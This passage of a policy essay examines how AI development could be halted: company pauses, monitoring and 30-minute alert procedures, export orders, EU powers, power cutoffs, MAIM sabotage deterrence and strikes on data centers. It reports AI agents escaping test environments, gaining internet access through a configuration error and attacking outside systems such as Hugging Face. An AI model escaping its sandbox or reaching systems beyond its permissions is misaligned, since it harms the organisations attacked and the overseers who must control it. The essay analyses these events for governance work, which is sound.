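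Both companies have since improved their monitoring, so they may be faster next time. The incidents also did little damage, and people might notice a serious attack sooner. On the other hand, the table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. In 83 days, 22 efforts like the Navier–Stokes one could run one after another.

### How fast a company can stop itself

A company can halt its own work faster than anyone else. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which its best models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

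OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes an emergency procedure. Automated monitors check what the models are doing, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it checks.

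Shutting down a job within about an hour of detection is fast. But the procedure works only if the monitor detects the danger, and it stops one job, not the whole project. Staff would also have to be willing to interrupt a very expensive run over an alarm that might be false.

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company built a system that automatically blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

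Neither company stopped altogether. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof on September 8, three weeks after announcing that it had paused its largest run. Pausing training does not stop agents that are already good enough to do the work.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI had to pause again, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 23 the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It had tightened security and barred internet access during their training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The second pause therefore lasted less than eight weeks.

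These pauses were voluntary. California's SB 53 gives such promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. But a company can change its policy if it explains why, and the fines are small.

### What governments can order

The fastest government action so far came in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The order banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*). It also asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Sy and Hudgins of PBS called the move unprecedented.

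The order used export control law, which can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even within the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

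The episode shows that the US government can take a leading model away from the public within hours, but not that it can stop a project. The order covered foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept using the models and training new ones. The Pentagon and other agencies did keep using them, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The policy researcher Helen Toner told the newspaper that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because it kept the models from allied governments that needed them to defend against hackers.

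The table compares this power with the other ways to stop a project.

| Means | Legal basis | Speed | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own pause | Its safety policy, partly enforceable in California | About an hour for one job, days for a training program | Other jobs and other companies |
| US export order | Export control law | Hours, in June 2026 | Use by Americans, and training |
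| European restriction | Article 93 of the AI Act | No fixed deadline | Models that never reach the European market |
| Court order under Anthropic's draft bill | None yet | Days to months | Anything short of an imminent catastrophe |
| Withholding chips | Export licenses | Immediate for new chips | Work on chips already installed |
| Cutting the power | Utility and emergency law | Minutes, once someone gives the order | Sites with their own generators |
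| Sabotage or attack | Claims of self-defense, which the target would dispute | Hours to days after a decision | Copies of the model elsewhere |

Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine companies that refuse. It would probably want to evaluate the model first, and it may hold talks with the company before making a formal request. This process could work well for a product with a known flaw, but it is too slow to stop a job that agents can finish in four days.

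The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the US government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so. But most of the evidence would be inside the company, and "imminent" is a hard standard to meet. Officials might be convinced that a model would help someone build a weapon within a year and still lose the case. A court test would protect companies from arbitrary orders, though, and the June episode suggests they need some protection.

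Withholding chips works best while a site is still under construction. At Abilene, racks of Nvidia chips were arriving in the first building about 13 months after land clearing began. Until then, a government could have delayed the project by stopping the delivery, but chips already delivered would have kept working even if later orders were blocked.

Cutting off electricity is faster, and some of the necessary law already exists. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires many new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator disconnect them during an emergency. The law is meant for power shortages, so officials would need another legal basis to cut off a dangerous AI project. Colossus 2 also has its own gas turbines, so someone would have to shut those down too.

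Each legal power in the table applies only within its own jurisdiction. An American court can't shut down a data center in China, and European fines have little effect on a company that doesn't do business in Europe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal for stopping a foreign project is to threaten to wreck it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. They expect each power to threaten the other's project, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

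The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side promises to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead strike a rival's AI project before it succeeded. The state would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with training runs, for instance by hacking them. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center or its power supply with cyberweapons, and finally with bombs or missiles. Each step would also be a warning to the rival that worse could follow.

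The plan works only if a country can see its rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage at first and add inspections later. They doubt that a country could escape by burying its data centers, because that would add years to construction and the country would fall behind in the race.

Critics have attacked almost every part of this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several of them.

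David Abecassis, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, thinks the decisive stage could pass too quickly for a rival to respond. If AI systems took over AI research, they might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. If the faster estimate is right, states could set the limit at an earlier stage, which would give them more time but weaker evidence. The incidents of 2026 also cast doubt on quick detection, because OpenAI took a week to notice an attack by its own models.

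Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A country that gives up its project loses it, and a country whose project a rival sabotages also loses it, so the country might as well try. One can put this as a condition for when racing makes sense:

chance of success × gain from success > chance of sabotage × extra loss

The extra loss is whatever the racer loses to sabotage beyond the project itself. If that is zero, any chance of success makes racing worthwhile. If sabotage works 90% of the time, the extra loss has to exceed 11% of the gain to deter the race. If it works half the time, the extra loss has to exceed the whole gain.

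Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent the race. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money and time protecting its project, which slows the project down. A country that ignores repeated warnings also makes its intentions clear. They add that their plan ties the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, so a rival might choose safer ones. I find this a persuasive case for delay, but in making it they concede much of Rehman's point about deterrence.

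Another criticism is that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They also think some vagueness is useful. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. But research inside an AI company is much harder to see than a cyberattack that takes down the power grid, and leaders could explain away an ambiguous intelligence report for the reasons given earlier.

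Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor visibility and sudden advances could catch states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. That's true, and inspections would probably help, but their reply doesn't show that a government relying on spies would know when to strike.

Better security may make that even harder. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, which makes spying and sabotage easier. Since then, Anthropic has moved about 150 engineers to security work and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and OpenAI has isolated its riskiest research. These measures help prevent AI agents from escaping and outsiders from stealing the companies' work, but they also make it harder for a foreign intelligence agency to see what a company is doing.

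### Attacks on data centers

In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration who now works at CNAS, raised the possibility of American attacks on Chinese AI projects. His report, *Superpowers and AGI*, considers what a country could do if its rival was about to reach artificial general intelligence first, including sending in saboteurs, launching a cyberattack or bombing the data centers. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event, Stokes urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

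Iran had already shown that data centers are vulnerable. On March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that a later attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai and that Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

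A country can take a building's computers offline by damaging only its cooling, transformers or generators. Air defenses and stronger walls help, but Brookings doubts they would reliably protect a site against repeated attacks by cheap drones.

The Gulf attacks are weaker evidence that an AI project could be stopped, because Iran was already at war and hit ordinary cloud services used by banks and payment companies. Sites deep inside the United States or China are much harder to reach, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defense against an armed attack, and training a model isn't obviously one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. But the United States and China could each veto any Security Council resolution authorizing an attack on them.

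Bombing one site might not achieve much either. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, only about 4% of the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. A country could also keep copies of its models elsewhere and build a replacement site in a year or two. To gain more than a short delay, an attacker would have to hit many sites, and probably the chip factories too.

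### Who would want to stop

The companies have a lot to gain from continuing. When they announced their pauses, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Their customers can also easily move to a competitor with a better model. Governments want the military and economic benefits, and they worry about losing to a rival. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physics.

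Some people at AI companies also want a way to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that although the companies now talked about "pacing", neither was stopping. Unlike a pause by one company, the letter addresses a company's reasonable fear that if it slows down, its competitors won't.

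The warnings that led to quick action in 2026 each described a specific problem with a specific model. The June export order followed research from a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Several people told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had the most influence. David Sacks, an ally of the administration, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem, but a person briefed on the conversations disputed that.

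The government's motives were only partly technical. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The article also describes bad relations between the administration and Anthropic. Officials might not act as quickly against a company they liked, or listen to a junior engineer the way they listened to Jassy.

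OpenAI and Anthropic paused only after their models had attacked or entered other organizations' systems. OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed earlier internal warnings. Altman attributed the slowdown to a series of observations as the models improved faster than expected, not to a single decisive event. Still, the biggest restrictions came after the Hugging Face attack. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively."

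Governments have generally responded more slowly to warnings that didn't involve a product they could take off the market. The US investigation of Megaspeed had produced no reported charges a year after Nvidia's inspectors failed to account for 50,000 chips. Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a task force and a rapid review, and its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.
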